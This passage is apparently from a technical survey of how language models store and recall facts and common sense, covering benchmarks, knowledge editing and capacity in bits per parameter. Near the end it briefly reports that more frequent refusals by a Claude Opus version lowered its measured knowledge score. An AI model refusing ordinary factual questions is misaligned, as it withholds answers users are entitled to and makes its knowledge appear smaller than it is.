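Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on direct ones.

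Thinking can help a model answer even questions that require no working out, such as where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking helps a model find facts it has stored. Thinking might instead make answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck, but models trained to think became more consistently correct on a given question. If the model were inferring the answer from other facts, thinking should often help with facts it has not encoded. It recovered at most about 20% of those, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model had failed to recall directly. As they acknowledge, this comparison is not conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer it.

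### Common sense that writers leave out

WikiProfile contains only encyclopedic facts, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other material. If the popularity result means that models have trouble recalling facts few people write about, they might have even more trouble with commonsense facts, since writers tend to leave out what everyone knows.

Colour is a simple test of this reporting bias. "Green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. When asked for the colour of most bananas, RoBERTa-large ranked green first. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours chosen by small language models matched biased text more closely than they matched human perception, and that, on average, the models exaggerated the bias for objects with one or a few typical colours.

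Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. They used 521 objects whose typical colours people had judged, and had each model complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The model's answer was whichever of 11 colours it gave the highest probability. The table covers the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots. Writers have the least reason to mention the colour of these objects. PaLM is a family of Google models.

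| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct, no examples | Correct, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | none | 43.9% | not applicable |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 40.4% | not reported |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

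The largest models overcame this form of the bias. If anything, the comparison with GPT-2 XL understates the difference, because GPT-2 XL was scored on the best of ten wordings for each object and the larger models on only one. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM model's errors and found only one plain mistake (red picnic baskets). The rest seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was made.

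The two columns of scores also show that a model can hold a fact without stating it. Five examples about other objects raised the largest PaLM's score by almost 28 points. Those examples do not give the colour of a carrot, so the model must already have held many of the colours that it failed to give without them. GPT-3 improved in the same way on ATOMIC 2020 after three examples.

It is unclear how large models overcome the bias. The word counts cover only phrases in which a colour directly precedes an object, so the models may learn the typical colour from longer passages. They may also have learned that "most bananas" calls for a different answer than "a banana". Either way, they would be using information in the text that simple counting misses, as Gordon and Van Durme's examples of implied knowledge would suggest.

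Colour is an easy case, and models trained on captioned pictures have not shown the same improvement. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) traces several weaknesses in their reasoning to what people leave out of captions. Its measurements suggest that larger models and more data do not fix these weaknesses, although it cautions that these trends may not hold at much greater scales. It found more promise in changing the instructions given to caption writers, which resembles ATOMIC's use of crowdworkers.

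### The same tuple in three tests

Common sense rarely comes with a source passage, so another way to look for hidden knowledge is to test one tuple in several settings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* with CoCo, a benchmark of about 39,000 sets of five-option multiple-choice questions built from ATOMIC.

The memorization questions are tuples rephrased as questions. For example, the answer to what happens to PersonX after playing a football game is "feel tired". The comprehension questions replace part of the head with a more general idea, such as a sport or a tiring event instead of the football game. The application questions combine two or three tuples. If football makes PersonX tired and tired people want to rest, the model should be able to say that PersonX will want to rest after the game.

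Li and colleagues scored comprehension only on tuples that a model had answered correctly in their original form. For application, they reported accuracy both on all questions and on those for which the model had answered every component tuple correctly.

| | Memorization | Comprehension | Application, all questions | Application, all components known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.5% | 94.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
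| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 87.4% | 65.2% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3% | 86.0% | 62.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.5% | 82.7% | 56.2% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 68.2% |

The models generalized a tuple more easily than they combined tuples. Questions that chained two tuples, as in the football example, were the hardest. GPT-4o got only 53.9% of these right when it had answered both component questions correctly. It got 90.9% right where the answer had to fit two tuples at once but needed no intermediate step. These failures differ from those in WikiProfile because the model could state each fact when asked but did not use the two together.

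Li and colleagues also worried about the opposite pattern, where a model answers an application question correctly but gets a component question wrong. Only 49.7% of GPT-4o's correct application answers came with correct answers to all the component questions, compared with 90.3% for people. The researchers call this a lack of faithfulness and attribute much of it to hallucination. Getting the components right did help, though. The published scores imply that GPT-4o answered about 54% of the chained questions correctly when it had missed neither component, compared with about 36% when it had missed at least one. Guessing would give 20%. Common sense offers many routes to the same conclusion, so a model can reasonably answer that someone will rest after football without choosing "feel tired" as the effect of the game.

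A correct answer on the "memorization" test also doesn't show that a model memorized the tuple. Two of the four wrong options in each question come from related tuples, and some may be reasonable answers. One of the researchers answered 87 of 100 random questions from the benchmark correctly. A model that picks "feel tired" may have stored that tuple, inferred it or only ranked it as more plausible than the other options, so CoCo cannot separate encoding from inference the way WikiProfile is meant to.

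Thinking had little effect on the memorization questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 79.8% to 81.5%, and telling it to recall relevant knowledge before answering raised it to 81.7%. The recall prompt helped more with application questions, raising accuracy from 75.1% to 80.4% when all components were known. In Wang and colleagues' study, reasoning first lowered the acceptance rate of ChatGPT's completions of ATOMIC 2020 statements by 17 points. Neither model was trained to think the way GPT-5 was, so the results may not hold for newer models. But they give no sign that models hold many commonsense tuples that they could state only after thinking.

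### Naming a relation and giving a reason

Researchers can also test common sense by hiding the relation instead of the tail. In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, pairs of phrases from ConceptNet and had it identify the relation between them. They drew 100 random pairs for each relation. In one version, the model read a definition of every relation and then ranked the relations for each pair. For most pairs, it did not rank the correct one first.

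In another version, the relations had numbers instead of names, and the model had to infer each one's meaning from three examples. When it chose among all the relations, its agreement with ConceptNet was 0.094 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and for 13 relations it answered IsA more often than the correct relation. When it chose among five, agreement rose to 0.385.

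Gawin and colleagues see promise in narrowing the choices before asking the model, but much of the improvement comes automatically from having fewer options. If the test covered all of ConceptNet's 36 core relations equally, the two kappas correspond to about 12% correct with the full list and 40% with five options. Guessing would get about 3% and 20%, so the model did roughly four times as well as chance with the full list but only twice as well with five options.

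Many pairs also fit more than one relation. ConceptNet connects "mango" and "salsa" by UsedFor, but PartOf would also be a reasonable answer. The low scores mainly show that GPT-4o mini did not reproduce ConceptNet's labels, a kind of convention that models learn through fine-tuning on a graph. GPT-4o mini may still have held the facts that connect most of the phrases.

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) avoids such labels by asking for explanations in ordinary language. Its 15,000 questions come from general rules about causes, written with help from GPT-5.1 and filled in with real people, places and events from Wikidata. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An is not a South Korean citizen and was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979. A model needs both the facts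 about the two people and the common sense that nobody can vote before being born.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched at least one of the listed reasons. Half the questions were about well-known entities and half were about obscure ones, as measured by how much information Wikidata has on them.

| Model | Correct, well-known entities | Correct, obscure entities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
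| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% |

Both halves of *CommonWhy* use the same rules and differ only in their entities. Obscurity changes scores by at most about four points, and for o3 the effect is small enough to be chance. In WikiProfile, by contrast, rarity lowered Gemini 3 Pro's direct recall by 21 points. Most of the errors in *CommonWhy* must therefore have a cause other than the difficulty of recalling obscure facts.

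Toroghi and colleagues attribute many of these failures to faulty causal reasoning, but the scoring may contribute. A valid reason counts as wrong if it is missing from the list of accepted reasons, and two annotators had to agree on every addition to that list. The scoring may be too lenient in another way, because many answers that the judge accepted included extra claims that neither Wikidata nor Wikipedia supported.

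Access to a knowledge graph hardly helped GPT-5.1. A method that has the model draft an answer and then corrects the draft's claims against Wikidata scored 62.3% on well-known entities and 56.2% on obscure ones, within two points of GPT-5.1 alone in both cases. The graph contained all the facts needed for the answers, but the model also needed a way to select the relevant ones and connect them to the question, which a graph does not supply.

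### One correct answer and sixteen

Stronger models than the ones in these studies are now available, and they rarely fail an easy question on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they answer such a question correctly on every attempt. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The prompts form 136 families of four similar prompts, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

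The main score is the probability that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four for each prompt in a family. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family's score is the product of this value over its four prompts. Suppose a model gives six correct answers to three of the prompts and five to the fourth. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

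The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. Their average family score was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right. Failing one prompt was only weakly related to failing others in the same family, so a missing skill probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

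Most of the gap is visual. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text alone and 64% to 89% on prompts with images. The published scores imply that families with images accounted for about five-sixths of GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall. More thinking barely helped with images. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking from high to low cut its family score from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

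The benchmark provides less evidence about common sense in text. Only 16 of its prompts are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category. More thinking raised the average family score in that category by about 14 points, but four families are too few for a reliable estimate. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model made an error that resembles a recall problem. It answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

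Kelly and colleagues also chose the prompts because earlier models had failed them, so the scores overstate how often models fail everyday questions. The results don't show that people are more consistent either, since nobody asked the raters the same question repeatedly. Individual raters got 90.8% of the original prompts right, fewer than the best models did, even though the benchmark kept only prompts that at least three of four raters had solved.

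### When people disagree

A test of reliability needs correct answers, and questions of common sense do not always have them. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Nguyen and colleagues had 2,046 people each rate 50 statements from a collection of 4,407, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it.

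They then put the same two questions to 35 language models. A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches the human majority, and its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority. Its overall score is the geometric mean:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, which placed it above 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. Within model families, tenfold increases in parameters were associated with an average gain of 8.6 points, but size predicted scores poorly across families. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, did about as well as a version of GPT-4.

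Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which statements people agree on. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" to a statement as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, and scored each statement by how widely that population shared it. Statement scores from two random halves of the human raters had a correlation of 0.60. The best model, Falcon-180B, had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, and GPT-4o had only 0.13. Chat models often answer with a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to represent divided opinion.

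The collection includes many proverbs and opinions, and people agreed much more about plain facts. Almost all the models also scored higher on facts and on statements about the physical world. A tuple such as (bread, MadeUpOf, wheat) would therefore probably cause less disagreement than these results suggest. The results are more relevant to the social tuples that make up most of ATOMIC 2020.

Disagreement of this kind changes what an acceptance rate means. If a share p of people would approve a statement, the chance that at least two of three random raters approve it is

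p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At 57% approval, the level for the saying about success, three raters would accept the statement about 60% of the time, so whether it counted as common sense would depend largely on who rated it.

The same formula shows that a high acceptance rate is possible with very different levels of agreement. Raters accepted 91.3% of ATOMIC 2020's own tuples. Everyone might approve 91.3% of them and nobody the rest, but the rate would be almost the same if, for every tuple, 82% of people approved and 18% objected. The raters' moderate agreement suggests that the actual pattern is somewhere between these two cases.

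Disagreement among raters also limits the search for hidden knowledge. GPT-5 either holds or lacks a definite fact when it fails to name Oasis, but a tail that two of three raters reject may reflect a belief that a third of people share.

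## Where knowledge sits in the parameters and how much fits

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of what its parameters contain. Researchers have also searched the parameters for individual facts and measured how many facts a given number of parameters can store. With those measurements, one can estimate whether a graph of a million tuples fits into 406 million parameters, and whether GPT-3 could have been too small to store the same knowledge.

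### Feed-forward layers as memories

The language models in these comparisons are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. If the model represents each word position by d numbers, an attention layer typically has 4d² weights and a feed-forward layer 8d², so about two-thirds of the weights are in the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, a layer computes

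FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x represents the text up to the current position, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. K and V are weight matrices whose rows are the keys kᵢ and the values vᵢ, with one key and one value per neuron. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the text, and the layer adds the value to its output in proportion to that response.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to bread and one that responds to the words "made of". Their keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In this small example, the three numbers in the output are scores for "butter", "wheat" and "wool". The bread neuron has the value (3, 2, 0) and the "made of" neuron has the value (0, 2, 3).

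| Text so far | x | Response of bread neuron | Response of "made of" neuron | Butter | Wheat | Wool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A sweater is made of | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bread is made of | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The layer completes the tuple (bread, MadeUpOf, wheat) correctly, although neither neuron ranks "wheat" first. The fact is in the combination.

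Geva and colleagues looked for such keys and values in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students identified at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. A pattern needed only three matching examples, but the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples.

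The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the word scored highest by a value matched the next word in the neuron's top example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in the later ones. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it means that few neurons simply pair a pattern with its next word.

Most predictions came from combinations of neurons, as in the bread example. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. GPT-2 XL also has too few neurons to hold each ATOMIC 2020 tuple in a separate one. Its 48 layers have 6,400 feed-forward neurons each, or 307,200 in total, and the training part of ATOMIC 2020 has more than three times as many tuples. *Transformer Key-Value Memories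 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and treats knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

### Locating a fact and rewriting it

If a few neurons hold a fact, changing them should change the model's answer. Damai Dai and colleagues tested this by turning the activity of what they called "knowledge neurons" up or down to make a model express a fact more or less strongly. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined causal tracing, a related method that works on whole layers.

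Tracing starts with a prompt the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run, but restores the original numbers at one layer and word position. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, those numbers carried information about the answer:

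tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy subject, restored numbers) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

On average, the effect was large in the early and middle feed-forward layers, at the last word of the subject. Kevin Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the value matrix V in one of these layers. ROME replaces V with V + abᵀ, where a has one number per neuron and b is a change to the layer's output. If m lists the neurons' responses to some text, the edit adds (m · a)b to the layer's output for that text.

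The two-neuron layer shows why such edits can damage other knowledge. Its response to "bread is made of" is (1, 1), the sum of its responses to "bread and" (1, 0) and "a sweater is made of" (0, 1). Any edit that changes the output for "bread is made of" must therefore change the output for at least one of the other two texts. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which makes this easier to avoid, and ROME uses statistics on other subjects to limit the damage. Researchers still routinely check whether an edit about one subject has altered answers about similar ones.

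Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME works best at the layer where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and edited each at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, the edits achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But tracing located many of these facts in other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

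Since nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation for tracing to explain. That objection is weaker for further experiments in which Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the edited weights held the original fact. Tracing shows where information passes through the network while the model processes a prompt, which may not be where the weights store it.

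### Editing common sense

A commonsense question usually has several right answers, unlike a factual question about the Space Needle, which has one. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty by having GPT-2 judge whether short statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. The statements came from two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was right about 51% of the time on PEP3k, close to guessing, and causal tracing found no clear location for its judgments. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 77%, and the tracing effects were concentrated in the early feed-forward layers. These results don't show whether fine-tuning added the knowledge or made existing knowledge usable, because causal tracing requires correct answers, and a model that guesses will show no pattern even if its weights hold the facts.

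Gupta and colleagues then corrected the fine-tuned model's mistakes with a version of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts at once. They adapted it to edit at the verb or the object as well as the subject. The best edits raised F1 from 76.5% to 91.9% on PEP3k and from 75.8% to 88.1% on 20Q. Further fine-tuning on the mistakes reached only 80.9% and 77.4%, even when they stopped training at the best moment.

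The edits were much less effective on related statements. The table covers mistakes that two sizes of GPT-2 both made. The edits were made at the verb for PEP3k and at the object for 20Q.

| | PEP3k before | PEP3k after | 20Q before | 20Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statements judged correctly | 0% | 87.9% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Paraphrases judged correctly | 33.6% | 37.4% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Supporting reasons judged correctly | 31.1% | 31.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
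| Unrelated judgments left unchanged | | 58.2% | | 84.3% |

On PEP3k, after an edit taught it that soil absorbs oil, the model would usually still misjudge "Dirt soaks up oil" and would often reverse its judgment about whether rocks absorb oil. The correction depended on the edited word. Replacing the verb with a synonym lowered the model's accuracy to 34.5%, while replacing the object left it at 71.1%.

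Some test statements are questionable, which makes the exact figures less reliable. GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases, and the official answers mark "Furniture can be noisy" as false, although chairs can creak. Even so, the small gains on paraphrases suggest that editing changed the model's judgments of particular sentences more than its knowledge of soil or furniture.

### The same fact under different tasks

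*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026, co-authored by Geva) found that the weights supporting a fact depend partly on the task. Different kinds of questions about the same fact can therefore draw on different weights, which would not happen if each fact had a single location.

The first experiment followed OLMo 3 7B, an open model, through 105 saved stages of its training. It covered 230 facts, such as the capital of France, and six tasks: completing a sentence, filling a gap, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. With a single store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one task should become available in every other task it has learned to perform. Write E(f, t) for the stage at which fact f first becomes retrievable in task t. The prediction is

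E(f, t) ≤ max(earliest stage for f in any other task, stage at which the model learned task t)

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-task pairs that could test it, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts that the model could produce in its own words usually carried over to other tasks, at rates of 40% to 90%, while facts that it could only recognize among options carried over at rates of 3% to 42%. The second range excludes the true-or-false task, which the model learned very late.

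These delays could arise even if the model keeps each fact in a single store. A weakly stored fact might let the model pick Paris from four cities but not produce "Paris" unaided, so the model would pass the first test long before the second. The researchers also found that the particular combination of fact and task accounted for 23% of the variation in the finished model's scores, beyond the difficulty of each fact and each task. This is harder to explain with a single store, though such an effect can also arise simply because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

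The second experiment searched directly for the weights in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and task, a program looked for a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Switching them off had to destroy the answer in that task, and copying their normal activity into a run with the subject's name blanked out had to restore it. Neither step was allowed to affect the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task.

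Such sets existed. For questions about official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the set for one task lowered accuracy in that task by 29% to 89%, while accuracy elsewhere fell by no more than 8%. Copying the activity back recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than on the original prompt.)

The search was designed to find separate parts, so it penalizes any neuron that also serves another task and would miss a store shared by all the tasks. The weaker drops, such as 29%, are consistent with such a store. The results are good evidence that some of the mechanism for retrieving a fact is specific to the task, but weaker evidence that a model keeps a separate copy of the fact for each task.

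The same sets of neurons help explain why reasoning improves recall. On a test about landmarks, switching off a task's own set lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B by 20% to 72% when it answered immediately, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set from another task lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered immediately, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. A model that writes out its reasoning can apparently recall a fact in several ways.

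These findings complicate the idea that fine-tuning on a graph adds an interface to a single store. If part of what retrieves a fact is specific to both the fact and the task, an interface that handles every fact alike cannot be the whole mechanism. Complete separation is also implausible. Da and colleagues got good answers from T5 after training it on only 69 tuples about other heads, so T5 must have used knowledge it had acquired from text in other forms. Producing a tail also resembles completing a sentence, and the facts that the OLMo model could produce transferred best. Most likely, the store is partly shared and has several routes into it, some much better developed than others. Nobody has repeated the search with commonsense tuples, and the neuron experiment used only facts that the models already retrieved well in every task.

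### Counting the bits in a model

Researchers can measure how much a model stores without knowing where. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so learning which of 1,024 equally likely answers is correct takes 10 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random attributes, which let them calculate exactly how many bits there were to learn.

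Each person had a gender, one of 67,200 birth dates, and one of 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. A place of work followed from the employer and added nothing. The information per person, apart from the name, is

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li turned these attributes into short biographies and trained language models on them from random weights. They measured a model's knowledge by how many bits of uncertainty it removed. A model that put all its probability on the right employer scored log₂ 263, or 8.0 bits, and one that split its probability equally between the right employer and one other scored 7.0. Each name added log₂(N₀/N) bits, where N is the number of people and N₀ = 160 million is the number of possible names. For 10 million people, that is 4 bits per name, which brings the total to about 516 million bits.

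When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Capacity hardly changed with the depth or width of the network, so a model with about 260 million parameters should be able to store the facts about those 10 million people. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Reducing the precision of each weight to 8 bits after training barely affected capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

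Models built without feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention weights can store facts too. With only 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, which suggests that these layers may help models learn facts faster.

Variety in the training text affected what the models could do with the facts. Models that always saw a person's biography in the same wording stored almost as many bits as models that saw it reworded. But earlier work by the same researchers found that a model trained on a single wording can recite the text and still fail almost completely when asked about the person. Capacity therefore measures what a model encodes, which is only an upper limit on what it can express.

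Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed facts and grammar altogether. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and there was no pattern to learn. The amount memorized is the information in the data minus what remains unpredictable to the trained model:

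memorized bits = (number of strings × 704) + Σ log₂ p(string)

As the researchers added strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision used in training raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has several possible causes. The biography models had to use some of their weights to learn English sentences, which didn't count toward the measured total. The random strings also appeared far more often in training. At the published batch size and number of steps, a model trained on 36,000 strings would see each one more than 50,000 times. When one model was trained on 8 million strings, with only about 256 exposures each, it memorized little more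 than half as much as it did on smaller sets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter when small transformers memorized random labels. The constant depends on the task and the training, so any calculation based on it gives only a rough estimate of scale.

### Estimating size from rare facts

If facts take up room, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this idea to estimate the sizes of commercial models whose developers do not publish them. The test has 1,400 questions, grouped into seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after a check for ambiguity. Examples include when a museum opened and what a little-known computer scientist works on. Reasoning helps little with such questions, because even someone who can narrow a founding date to a span of 500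 years needs about 9 more bits of information to give the year.

Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. Reading the line backwards gives an estimate of N, the number of parameters, from the accuracy A:

N = 10^((A − β)/α)

where α is the slope, 0.159, and β is the intercept of the fitted line. A lead of 10 points implies a model about 4.3 times as large. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The open models include hardly any with more than a trillion parameters, so the estimate is also an extrapolation.

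Refusals can distort the result further, since a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that lacks the answer. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. The estimate is based on the answers a model gives under one prompt, so it is at best a lower limit on the knowledge stored in the weights.

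Part of the relationship between size and accuracy also comes from how the questions were selected. Li sorted the questions into levels by which of six increasingly strong models could answer them, and dropped any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Scores on SimpleQA, an independently compiled test of facts, were almost as closely related to size, but they were available for only ten of the open models.

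Better training has let small models reason like the large models of a few years earlier, but it has not given them the large models' stock of obscure facts. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about two percentage points a month. Accuracy on Li's rare facts rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

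Besides the model being large enough, a fact must appear often enough in the training data for the model to learn it. For the best-known entities in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Li attributes this to people mentioning a famous bridge far more often than its opening year. This resembles reporting bias, in which writers leave out common sense because every reader has it, but here they leave out the year because few readers need it.

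### Whether ATOMIC 2020 fits in BART

The 2020 knowledge model made from BART had 406 million parameters and 1,076,880 training tuples. Suppose that storing a tail, given its head and relation, takes 40 bits. This is a generous allowance, equivalent to picking one tail out of about a trillion equally likely ones. A pretrained model that already gave a tail a probability of 0.2% would need only 9 bits to learn it. At 40 bits each, the tails add up to

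1,076,880 × 40 ≈ 43 million bits

At 2 bits per parameter, BART's capacity is

406,000,000 × 2 = 812 million bits

The graph would need about 5% of the room. The conclusion survives any of the measured values.

| Bits per parameter | How measured | BART's capacity | Share needed for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | random labels | 325 million bits | 13% |
| 1 | biographies, 100 exposures | 406 million bits | 11% |
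| 2 | biographies, 1,000 exposures | 812 million bits | 5% |
| 3.6 | random strings | 1,462 million bits | 3% |

Even uncompressed, the text of the training tuples is roughly 520 million bits, which is below the capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

The calculation does not subtract the capacity BART had already used in pretraining, and nobody has measured how much was left. If there was too little, the new tuples would have displaced older knowledge, as happened when Kaplan and colleagues taught models new facts. The measurements also come from models that generate text from left to right, while BART has a separate encoder for reading its input, so its constant may differ.

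COMET had room for the whole graph but almost certainly did not memorize it. Storing 2 bits per parameter requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and COMET saw each tuple only once. It probably kept mostly the patterns that recur across many tuples.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 was large enough to hold the graph's content, so a lack of capacity does not explain its lower score. At 2 bits per parameter, its 175 billion parameters could hold 350 billion bits, about 8,000 times the content of the graph. GPT-3 may have missed some commonsense statements because its training text seldom contained them or because the prompt did not elicit them.

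Facts about individual entities need far more space than commonsense generalizations, each of which takes a few bits to store and covers thousands of cases. Li cites an estimate that memorizing everything in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, some 2,500 times as many as BART has, and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li are more optimistic and calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their figure assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact, which ordinary text does not provide for obscure subjects. No amount of curation would let a small model hold all these facts, because knowing when one bridge opened hardly helps predict when another did.

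Curation also keeps worthless text from reducing how much a small model learns. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with worthless text in a ratio of one to seven. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless text. Marking the useful passages with a special token at the start reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. If the factor of 20 applied to a model of BART's size, its capacity for useful facts would fall from 406 million bits to about 20 million, less than half of what the graph requires. A small model could then fail to learn facts from mixed text that it has ample room to learn from a clean graph. A larger model can tolerate the loss, and it has space for the rare facts that no commonsense graph contains.
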